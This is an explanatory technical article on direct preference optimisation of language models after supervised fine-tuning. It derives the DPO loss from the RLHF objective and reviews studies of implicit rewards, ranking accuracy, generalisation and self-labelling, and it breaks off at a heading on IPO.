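# Direct preference optimisation of language models after supervised fine-tuning

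## From a supervised fine-tuned model to preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on a fixed set of answer pairs, each with one answer labelled as better. It starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues published the method in May 2023, in *Direct Preference Optimization*, as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the first ChatGPT. In RLHF, developers fit a separate model that scores answers, then have the language model write new answers during training and adjust it according to their scores. DPO needs no scoring model or new answers, and updates the language model using a single loss function on the stored pairs.

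Supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are both post-training methods, which developers apply to a model after pretraining has taught it to predict text from the web. The DPO loss builds on three ideas: how a model assigns a probability to a whole answer, why imitating good answers is not enough, and how a preference is linked mathematically to a score.

### The probability of a whole response

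A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a complete response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these steps:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it, and $T$ is the length of the response. The symbol $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. In this field, "the policy" means the language model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses.

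The product of many token probabilities quickly becomes too small to work with easily. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a total probability of about $6 \times 10^{-61}$. Researchers therefore use the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The same response has a log probability of about −139. Each additional token adds a term that is zero or negative, so long responses tend to have lower log probabilities than short ones, whatever their quality.

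### What supervised fine-tuning does, and where imitation stops

A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may go on to ask for the capital of Germany, an example from the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by training the model on prompts with example responses. The loss is the one used in pretraining, the negative log probability of each token, except that developers leave the prompt tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to produce answers and not questions:

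$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

SFT changes the model more gently than pretraining does. For OLMo 2, an open model, the peak learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was $3 \times 10^{-4}$ in pretraining and $1 \times 10^{-5}$ in SFT. SFT datasets have grown from roughly 10,000 examples for OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 to about a million for the open Tülu 3 recipe in 2024, according to Lambert's *Training Overview*.

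The SFT loss includes only the example response. Raising that response's probability must lower the total probability of the others, but the loss does not specify which ones should become less likely. If the training data contain both fluent summaries that capture a document's main point and fluent summaries that miss it, SFT makes both kinds more likely, roughly in proportion to how often they occur. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population holds. Developers may want a model to know of it, but certainly not to repeat it in half of its answers. Better examples would help, but people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, counts this among the main reasons for collecting comparisons.

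*SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) measured how much it helps to train on the worse answer as well as the better one. The researchers fine-tuned a model of 770 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts, then measured how often a larger ranking model preferred its summaries to human-written ones. The rate was 44.96% for the SFT model. Further SFT on only the summaries that people had preferred raised it to 51.65%. Training on the rejected summaries as well, with a loss that pushes the log probability of the preferred summary above that of the rejected one, gave a rate of 82.92%.

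Part of that gap may not reflect better summaries, because the summaries had grown from about 24 words to 41 and the ranking model had learned from the same human judgements that the researchers trained on. But human raters also found an improvement. On 100 posts, they compared summaries from a close variant of the method, the SFT model, and a model with further SFT on its own best samples, along with human-written summaries. They picked the variant's summary as the best 73% of the time and the further-tuned model's 5% of the time, and the variant kept its advantage among summaries of similar length.

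### Preference pairs and the people or models that label them

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing"). "Chosen" means only that one response was better than the other, so both may be correct or both wrong.

Human annotators often record more than which response they prefer. They may rate the strength of their preference on a five-point or eight-point scale, which developers then usually reduce to a win or loss. A reward model, a network trained on earlier preferences to score responses, can label pairs without further human work, as can a general-purpose language model that follows written grading instructions. In some domains, a program is enough. For a mathematics problem, it can check the solutions and label a correct one as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected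 response.

UltraFeedback, a dataset often used in DPO research, uses a language model as the judge. To build it, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 instructions, had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one, and asked GPT-4 to score the answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Researchers commonly turn such scores into pairs by taking the highest-scoring answer as chosen and a random lower-scoring one as rejected.

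Labels from a language model are far cheaper than human ones and work about as well in academic experiments, though Lambert notes that frontier laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Both kinds of label are biased. For instance, both human and machine judges tend to favour longer answers, and a model trained on their labels can learn to write longer answers.

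### From preferences to scores: the Bradley-Terry model

To learn from pairs, a developer needs an assumption about how preferences arise. Nearly all work in this area uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which every response has a hidden reward $r(x, y)$ and the chance that a judge prefers one response depends on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

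The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A response whose reward is one unit higher has a probability of 0.73, and one whose reward is two units higher has a probability of 0.88. Rewards of 7 and 6 give the same probabilities as rewards of 2 and 1, so the absolute level of reward for a prompt cannot be determined from preference pairs, a property that the derivation of DPO depends on.

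The Bradley-Terry model was originally used to rate players from the results of their matches. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that the case for applying it to language models is less obvious than its popularity suggests, because most responses are compared with very few others. Human preferences also violate its assumptions. A single scale of reward implies that if A is usually preferred to B, and B to C, then A is usually preferred to C. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, review evidence of cycles, which appear when different qualities decide different comparisons, and of annotators who want different things, neither of which a single reward function can represent.

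### The RLHF objective and its penalty

RLHF applies the Bradley-Terry model in two stages after SFT. First, developers train a reward model $r_\phi$ on the pairs by minimising $-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$, which is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. Second, they train the policy to write responses that score highly.

The second stage needs a brake. A reward model is reliable only for text like the text it has seen, and a policy in pursuit of high scores will drift towards responses where the scores mean little. Developers therefore penalise distance from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model, and they measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

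$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so it is not a distance in the strict sense. For example, a prompt might have only two possible responses, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 under the reference and 0.9 and 0.1 under the policy. The divergence from policy to reference is then 0.37, but with the roles exchanged it is 0.51.

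The full objective sets expected reward against this penalty:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The coefficient $\beta$ (beta) controls how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the supervised fine-tuned model. In the example, suppose the first response has reward 1 and the second has reward 0. Changing their probabilities from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1 raises the expected reward by 0.4. This gain exceeds the penalty of 0.037 when $\beta = 0.1$, but not the penalty of 0.74 when $\beta = 2$, so in the second case keeping the original probabilities is better than making this change.

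Ordinary gradient descent cannot optimise this objective directly, because the reward depends on discrete tokens that the policy samples. The usual solution has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO works, but it keeps a reward network and a value network (which predicts future reward) in memory, each possibly as large as the policy, and training pauses in every round to generate text. Zhao and colleagues add that tuning PPO takes specialist experience.

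### The offline pipeline

Several groups looked for a way to train on the pairs directly. SLiC-HF, the contrastive method in the Reddit experiment, came first, and Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, calls it the first modern algorithm of this family, though it never caught on. Its loss reaches zero once the log probability of the chosen response exceeds that of the rejected one by a fixed amount, and an added SFT term holds the model near its starting point. DPO followed in the same month. It keeps the RLHF objective, reference model and all, but reaches it by another route. The whole procedure has four steps:

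1. Train a model with SFT.
2. Freeze a copy of it as the reference model.
3. Collect prompts with two responses each, and have a judge label the better one.
4. Train the policy, which starts as another copy of the SFT model, to minimise a loss that compares its probabilities for the two responses with those of the reference.

In the original recipe, the SFT model generates both responses in step 3. Developers who use a public dataset may not have access to the model that generated its responses. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first run SFT on the chosen responses and use the resulting model as the reference. Because the pairs and the reference model stay fixed, a developer can compute the reference probabilities once, before training. Lambert estimates that this halves peak memory.

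DPO in its original form is offline, meaning that the dataset of preference pairs stays fixed throughout training. In online training, such as RLHF with PPO, the policy generates new responses during training, and a reward model or another judge labels them. Researchers have since built online versions of DPO that sample new pairs from the current policy.

Preference data also differ in who wrote the responses. On-policy data come from the model being trained, and off-policy data come from other models or from people. Reinforcement learning researchers apply "on-policy" only to text from the exact current version of the policy, but in preference tuning the word usually also covers text from an earlier checkpoint, such as the SFT model, as the RLHF Book's *Definitions* explain. An offline dataset can therefore be on-policy in the looser sense, though UltraFeedback, which is offline, is also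 off-policy for almost any model trained on it. In early work, Zhao and colleagues found that when they trained on pairs written by other models, the summaries kept growing longer and never settled, whereas training on pairs from their own SFT model converged. They suspected that the unfamiliar text was the cause, but did not test this separately.

### Win rates as a measure of success

Most studies of DPO report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the trained model's answer to a baseline's. On AlpacaEval, the best-known benchmark of this kind, the tested model answers the same 805 instructions as the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, which also acts as the judge.

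The first version was easy to game. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues prompted the baseline model for concise answers and then for detailed ones, and its win rate against its own standard answers rose from 22.9% to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fitted a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the instruction and the difference in length. Setting the length difference to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, which was 41.9% for the concise prompt and 51.6% for the detailed one. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. *RainbowPO* (2024), a study of combined DPO variants, uses the name AlpacaEval 2 for this corrected version.

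The judge is still a language model. A policy trained on UltraFeedback learns from GPT-4's preferences, and AlpacaEval 2 then grades it using a closely related model, so a higher score may partly reflect a closer match to the preferences of one model family.

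## The DPO loss and the reward it implies

RLHF first trains a reward model on preferences, then uses it to train a policy. Rafailov and colleagues started from the exact theoretical solution to the second stage, a formula that gives the policy that best balances reward against distance from the reference model, for any reward function. Inverting the formula gives the reward function for which a particular policy is best. Developers can therefore write the Bradley-Terry loss, which normally trains a reward model, in terms of the policy and use it to train the policy.

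### The best policy for a known reward

The RLHF objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. Both are averages over responses sampled from the policy, so for a single prompt they fit inside one average (with $\pi(y)$ as shorthand for $\pi(y \mid x)$ from here on):

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \right]$$

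Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimisation with the same solution. The reward term $r/\beta$ equals $\log \exp(r/\beta)$, so it can move into the denominator of the fraction:

$$\min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)} \right]$$

This is almost a KL divergence, but the denominator is not a probability distribution, because its values over all responses do not add up to one. Dividing them by their sum, the partition function $Z(x)$, corrects that and defines a new distribution $\pi^*$:

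$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

With $\pi^*$ in place, the objective becomes

$$\min_{\pi} \; D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$$

The partition function depends on the prompt, the reward and the reference model but not on the policy, so the policy affects only the first term. The divergence is smallest when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy if the policy can be any distribution.

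The optimal policy is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by the exponential of (reward / $\beta$), then normalised. In the earlier example of two responses with reference probabilities of 0.5 each and rewards of 1 and 0, setting $\beta = 2$ gives factors of about 1.65 and 1, so the probabilities become 0.62 and 0.38. At $\beta = 0.1$ the first factor is about 22,000, and the better response gets nearly all the probability. A response with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability under the optimal policy, however high its reward.

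This solution was known before DPO, but it is hard to use directly because the partition function is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{940}$ responses of 200 tokens.

### From the reward to the loss

Taking the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

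The partition function is still there, but the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} \right)$$

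This expresses the probability of a human preference through the optimal policy alone. That policy is unknown, so the last step puts a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place and looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The DPO loss for one pair is the negative log probability of its label, and training minimises the average of this loss over the dataset:

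$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} \right)$$

It is the logistic loss that trains the reward model in RLHF, with one substitution. Where RLHF has the output of a separate network, DPO has the implicit reward

$$\hat{r}_\theta(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

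The reward margin is the difference between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that DPO fits a reward model whose best policy is immediately available, although people often think it trains a policy without any reward model.

The same cancellation works when a judge ranks several answers instead of two. Rafailov and colleagues derive a version of the loss for the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to full rankings, but developers seldom use it.

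### One pair, step by step

The loss for one pair needs four numbers, the log probability of each response under the policy and under the reference model. Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that some way into training the values are these:

| Response | Log probability, reference | Log probability, policy | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −38 | +2 | 0.2 |
| Rejected | −35 | −43 | −8 | −0.8 |

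The reward margin is 0.2 − (−0.8) = 1.0. The modelled probability that a judge prefers the chosen response is $\sigma(1.0) = 0.73$, and the loss is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$. At the start of training the policy is identical to the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero, the modelled probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69.

Most of this margin comes from the rejected response becoming less likely. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so it would be the same if both responses had become less likely, with the chosen one at −45 and the rejected one at −50.

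Beta sets how far the policy must move to reach a given loss. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. At 0.5, the same log probabilities would give a margin of 5 and a loss of 0.007, so a much smaller movement would reach a loss of 0.31. Their code also returns the two implicit rewards, detached from the gradient, so developers can track them without affecting training.

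### Which rewards a policy can express

Rafailov and colleagues prove that replacing a separate reward network with a ratio of probabilities does not meaningfully limit the rewards that DPO can learn. They call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, so that $r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x)$. Equivalent functions give the same preference probabilities for any two responses to a prompt. They also have the same optimal policy under the RLHF objective, because adding $f(x)$ multiplies both the weight of every response and the partition function by $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$, which cancels.

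Every such class contains a reward function of the form $\beta \log \big(\pi(y) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$ for some policy $\pi$, provided that $\beta$ is positive and the reference model gives every response a probability above zero (Theorem 1 of the paper). The proof subtracts $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward in the class. This term depends only on the prompt, so the new reward stays in the class. It has the required form, with the optimal policy as $\pi$, by the formula for the reward.

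Each class contains exactly one reward of this form. If two such rewards differed by $f(x)$, one policy would equal the other multiplied by $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$. Each policy's probabilities add up to one, so that factor must be one and $f(x)$ must be zero.

With the two-response example and $\beta = 1$, rewards of 1 and 0 give $\log Z = 0.62$, so the implicit rewards are 0.38 and −0.62. Rewards of 7 and 6 give $\log Z = 6.62$ and the same two implicit rewards. DPO discards the absolute level of reward for each prompt. *Reward Auditor* (2025), a study of how reward models perform under perturbed inputs, treats the partition function as irrelevant when comparing answers to one prompt. Implicit rewards for answers to different prompts have no common zero, so comparing them means little.

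Rafailov and colleagues also use the partition function to explain some of PPO's instability. Subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from the reward does not change the best policy, but without this subtraction the gradients that PPO estimates from samples can vary widely. Developers compensate by training a value network, which can be difficult, or by subtracting the score of a human-written answer. DPO's implicit reward needs neither correction.

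The argument assumes what the paper calls "a general non-parametric policy class", meaning that the policy can represent any probability distribution over responses for every prompt. A real language model has a fixed set of parameters that all prompts share, so it may be unable to represent the optimal policy. The theorem also concerns which rewards a policy can express, and a finite dataset fixes the margins only for the pairs it contains. Experiments are needed to test whether the implicit reward is also right about other responses.

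### Whether trained models rank responses correctly by probability

Language models trained on preferences often give the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the chosen response the higher probability. They tested released models trained with DPO or RLHF, including Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO, on samples of 1,000 pairs from common preference datasets. Most of the models scored below 60%.

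On one of these datasets, AlpacaFarm, four models scored between 40% and 42%. Length partly explains these low scores, since chosen responses are often longer and every extra token lowers the log probability. Dividing each log probability by the response's length raised the scores to 53% or 54%.

Perfect training would not necessarily give 100% either, because the penalty holds the policy near a reference model that may rank the pair wrongly. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers the chosen response, the optimal policy satisfies

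$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} \left( \frac{\alpha}{1 - \alpha} \right)^{1/\beta}$$

In the worked pair, the reference model gives the rejected response about 150 times the probability of the chosen one. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy makes the chosen response more probable only if more than 62% of raters prefer it. Chen and colleagues used the formula to compute the ranking accuracy of an ideally trained model over a range of values of $\beta$. On AlpacaFarm, the median accuracy for each of the four models was between 93% and 99% without the length adjustment, so the reference model's errors alone cannot explain scores near 40%.

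To see where training falls short, researchers ran DPO on GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, using Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, and followed individual training pairs as the loss fell. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly when the validation loss was lowest. The loss fell mainly because the margins grew on pairs that were already in the right order.

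A simple result in the paper explains how the loss can fall so much without the ranking improving. If the reference model's log probability for the rejected response exceeds that for the chosen one by $c$, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once the loss is at or below $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. For the worked pair, $c$ is 5 and the threshold is 0.47. At a loss of 0.5, well below the initial 0.69, the policy would still give the rejected response about twice the probability of the chosen one. If the rejected response is 70 tokens shorter and tokens have an average probability of one half, $c$ is close to 50 and the loss must fall below about 0.007. Chen and colleagues indeed found that the hardest pairs to learn were much longer than the easy ones.

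We can infer little from these results about the quality of the implicit reward, which compares the policy's probability for each response with the reference model's. At a loss of 0.5, the implicit reward ranks the pair in the worked example correctly, even though the raw probabilities do not. Chen and colleagues consider the raw ranking more important in practice, because users receive samples from the policy and not from the ratio, but they do not recommend using it to measure quality. When they checked a Pythia 2.8B model at intervals during DPO training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

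### The implicit reward against a separate reward model

A direct test of the implicit reward counts how often it is higher for the better response in pairs the model has not seen. DPO models did well on *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, except on test sets taken from earlier work. *RM-Bench* (2024), which tests whether reward models can detect subtle errors and ignore style, found that DPO models did better than comparable models trained as classifiers. However, both benchmarks compared released models, which differ in their training data and base models, so the results cannot isolate the effect of how the reward is computed.

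Scoring with a DPO model also requires its reference model, which some developers do not name. Without it, evaluators can omit the reference term and score by the policy's probability alone, but *RewardBench* reports clear drops in accuracy for the ten DPO models it tested this way.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained three instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, each as an explicit reward model and with DPO on the same preferences. An explicit reward model is the usual kind, with an added output layer that produces a score. The preferences came from UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena conversations or Anthropic's dialogue dataset. The researchers then tested both types on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on five other datasets.

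The explicit reward model and the implicit reward were about equally accurate on the held-out pairs, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments, but on the other datasets the explicit model was ahead in over 90%. The implicit reward's accuracy on those datasets was lower by 3 percentage points on average and by 7 at most. For Gemma-2B trained on the Anthropic data, both scored 70.8% on held-out pairs, but on the other datasets the implicit reward averaged 59.7% and the explicit model 64.1%.

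The other datasets differed in both prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues also varied each separately with Gemma-2B. In one test, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and evaluated on summaries of news articles. In another, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts and collected new responses from versions of Llama 3, with GPT-4 as the judge. The explicit model did better in both tests, but the implicit reward did better on some individual datasets. After training on Arena conversations, Gemma-2B's implicit reward was about one point more accurate than the explicit model on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another chat dataset.

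### Why the implicit reward depends on wording

The gap is surprising because the two types of reward model can share their data, loss function and starting network. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause. One explanation in earlier work was that an implicit reward model has the harder task, because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them, while an explicit one only has to recognise them.

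Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit reward model can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ without the total probability of correct answers growing by more than a factor of $\exp(\delta/\beta)$. With a margin of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. If the reference model has a one in $10^{30}$ chance of writing a correct answer, the trained model can rank answers perfectly and still almost never write a correct one.

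They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but believed to be hard to find in general. They trained Pythia-1B to tell valid routes from invalid ones. The implicit reward was right on 99.3% of test pairs and the explicit reward model on 98.0%, yet the policy behind the implicit reward failed to generate any valid routes.

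Their own explanation concerns how a training step on one response changes the reward of another. An explicit reward model computes its score from the hidden representation of the response, a vector of numbers that the network produces for the text as a whole. If a gradient step changes only the output layer, the reward of an unseen response $\bar{y}$ to a prompt $\bar{x}$ changes in proportion to

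$$\big\langle h_{\bar{x}, \bar{y}}, \; h_{x, y_w} - h_{x, y_l} \big\rangle$$

where $h$ is the hidden representation and the brackets denote the inner product, a measure of how well two vectors line up. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so a paraphrase of a chosen response gains reward along with it.

The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and the formula for how a training step changes the reward of an unseen response compares every token of that response with every token of the training responses. The step tends to raise the reward of a response that resembles the chosen one where their tokens match, but it can lower that reward where the tokens differ and could plausibly replace each other. The model's next-token probabilities must add up to one, so making "excellent" more likely can take probability away from "great". Training on a chosen response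 can therefore reduce the reward of another response with the same meaning.

Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit reward model trained on single-token responses stays at 50% accuracy on pairs of tokens that did not appear in training. An explicit reward model can do better if its representations separate good responses from bad. Their analysis assumes that the hidden representations stay fixed, although they change in real training.

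To test the explanation when all parameters are trained, they used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four chosen responses that agreed and four rejected ones that disagreed, then trained both types of reward model from four small language models. Both types were always right on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still always right, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. This is far worse than guessing, so training had reversed how the implicit models ranked the paraphrases. However, the training data contained only eight different responses, which made the setting unusually favourable to learning particular words.

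The effect was smaller on ordinary preference data. Razin and colleagues trained six models of between 1 and 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, and separately on RewardMATH, a dataset of mathematical solutions. They tested them on held-out pairs, on pairs with similar content in different wording, and on pairs from other domains. For UltraFeedback, the reworded pairs were paraphrases and translations of the test responses, and the other domains were mathematics and code. The table gives average accuracy, where 0.5 is the level of guessing:

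| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| UltraFeedback | Reworded or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| UltraFeedback | Other domains | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| RewardMATH | Similar content, different wording | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| RewardMATH | Other domains | 0.505 | 0.517 |

The results for different wording fit the explanation, especially in mathematics, where the implicit reward's accuracy fell from near-perfect to little better than guessing. Two other differences between implicit and explicit reward models did not account for the gap. The gap remained when the researchers trained explicit models on the representations of every token in the response, and when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward.

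The advantage of the implicit reward in other domains is less certain. Lin and colleagues also trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback and tested it on the reasoning section of RewardBench, which covers mathematics and code. The explicit model scored 83.0% and the implicit reward 71.7%, the opposite of the order Razin and colleagues found. The two studies also disagree about held-out UltraFeedback pairs, where Lin and colleagues found a gap of at most 3 points and Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than 10. The studies used different base models and training settings, so the size of the disadvantage probably depends on these choices.

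The explicit reward again did better in *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), which tested whether reward models can adjust to what a particular user wants. For each of 1,097 items, language models wrote four answers in contrasting styles, then wrote prompts for each answer that it would suit best. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for a different answer from a request to explain it to teenagers at a safety workshop.

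Zhou and Li compared two versions of Tülu 3, an explicit reward model and a DPO model, both built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The explicit reward model chose the more suitable of two answers 62.7% of the time, and the DPO model's implicit reward did so 55.4% of the time. When picking the best of four answers, where guessing gives 25%, they were right 39.3% and 31.1% of the time. The benchmark is hard for both types, since even the best explicit model in the study reached only 70.0% on pairs. It also measures how well an answer's style matches the request more than the answer's general quality, and the training of the two versions may also have differed in other ways.

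### Labelling new pairs with the implicit reward

The implicit reward is imperfect, but it can still be useful because, once DPO training has finished, the policy and its reference model can score any new response without further human labels. Rafailov and colleagues left open whether a policy could improve by labelling its own answers this way. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) instead uses the scores to select training pairs, based on the difference between the implicit rewards of the two responses in each pair.

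Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, showed that self-labelling can work. Their method, DICE, starts from a model that has already had one round of DPO. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and its implicit reward scores them. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen response and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. Another round of DPO then trains the model on these pairs, with the model from before that round as the new reference.

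The labels needed two corrections. Without them, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, and repeated rounds would have encouraged ever longer text. Chen, Liu and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for each character:

$$r_{\text{LR}}(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \alpha |y|$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the answer and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. They searched for the $\alpha$ that brought the average difference in length closest to zero, and 0.023 reduced it to −21 characters. They also mixed original preference pairs into each round, because training on the model's own labels alone could make it forget what it had learned from the original data.

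With both corrections, DICE raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 8.0 percentage points for a model based on Zephyr 7B and by 9.4 points for one based on Llama 3 8B. It was also competitive with explicit reward models trained on the same initial preferences.

Lin and colleagues found a larger difference between the two kinds of label. They trained Gemma-2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, then ran two further rounds on new prompts, sampling eight answers to each and labelling the best and worst. The length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with labels from an explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward. They used a smaller model than DICE did and, unlike DICE, did not penalise length or mix in some of the original preference pairs. Their prompts also came from a new source, while DICE reused prompts from the original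 preference data, on which the implicit reward is likely to be more accurate.

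## When DPO misses the best policy: results from theory

DPO and RLHF have the same best policy only under ideal conditions. Raters must sometimes disagree, because unanimous preferences imply infinite rewards. The preference pairs must cover the responses the policy might generate, and the policy must be able to represent the true reward. Theorists have studied what happens when each condition fails, mostly in examples with a few responses, where they can calculate the best policy exactly.

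### Unanimous preferences

Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers the chosen response in a pair. If the reward margin is $m$, the average DPO loss over their labels is

$$-\alpha \log \sigma(m) - (1 - \alpha) \log \sigma(-m)$$

This loss is lowest when $\sigma(m) = \alpha$, so the best margin is $\log\big(\alpha / (1 - \alpha)\big)$, which is 1.39 for a share of 0.8 and 4.60 for a share of 0.99. If all raters agree, only the first term remains. It keeps falling towards zero as the margin grows, from 0.0067 at a margin of 5 to 0.000045 at a margin of 10, so no finite margin is best.

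Changing $\beta$ does not help, because it affects only how far the policy must move to reach a given margin. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two responses, one of which everyone prefers. DPO's optimal policy assigns the other response zero probability whatever the value of $\beta$, so the KL penalty has no effect.

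Unanimity is common in preference data. Many datasets have a single label for each pair, so the observed share of raters preferring a response is always 0 or 1. Even with five raters per pair, if 80% of people prefer one response, all five raters will choose it about a third of the time. If a response appears only once and loses, one label can therefore be enough to make its optimal probability zero.

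In theory, RLHF has the same problem, because the reward model that best fits the labels would also give infinite rewards. In practice, developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits the labels and its rewards stay finite. The KL penalty can then keep the policy near the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise. Developers can stop training early, but then the length of training helps to determine how far the policy moves, which $\beta$ was meant to control.

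### IPO and its squared loss

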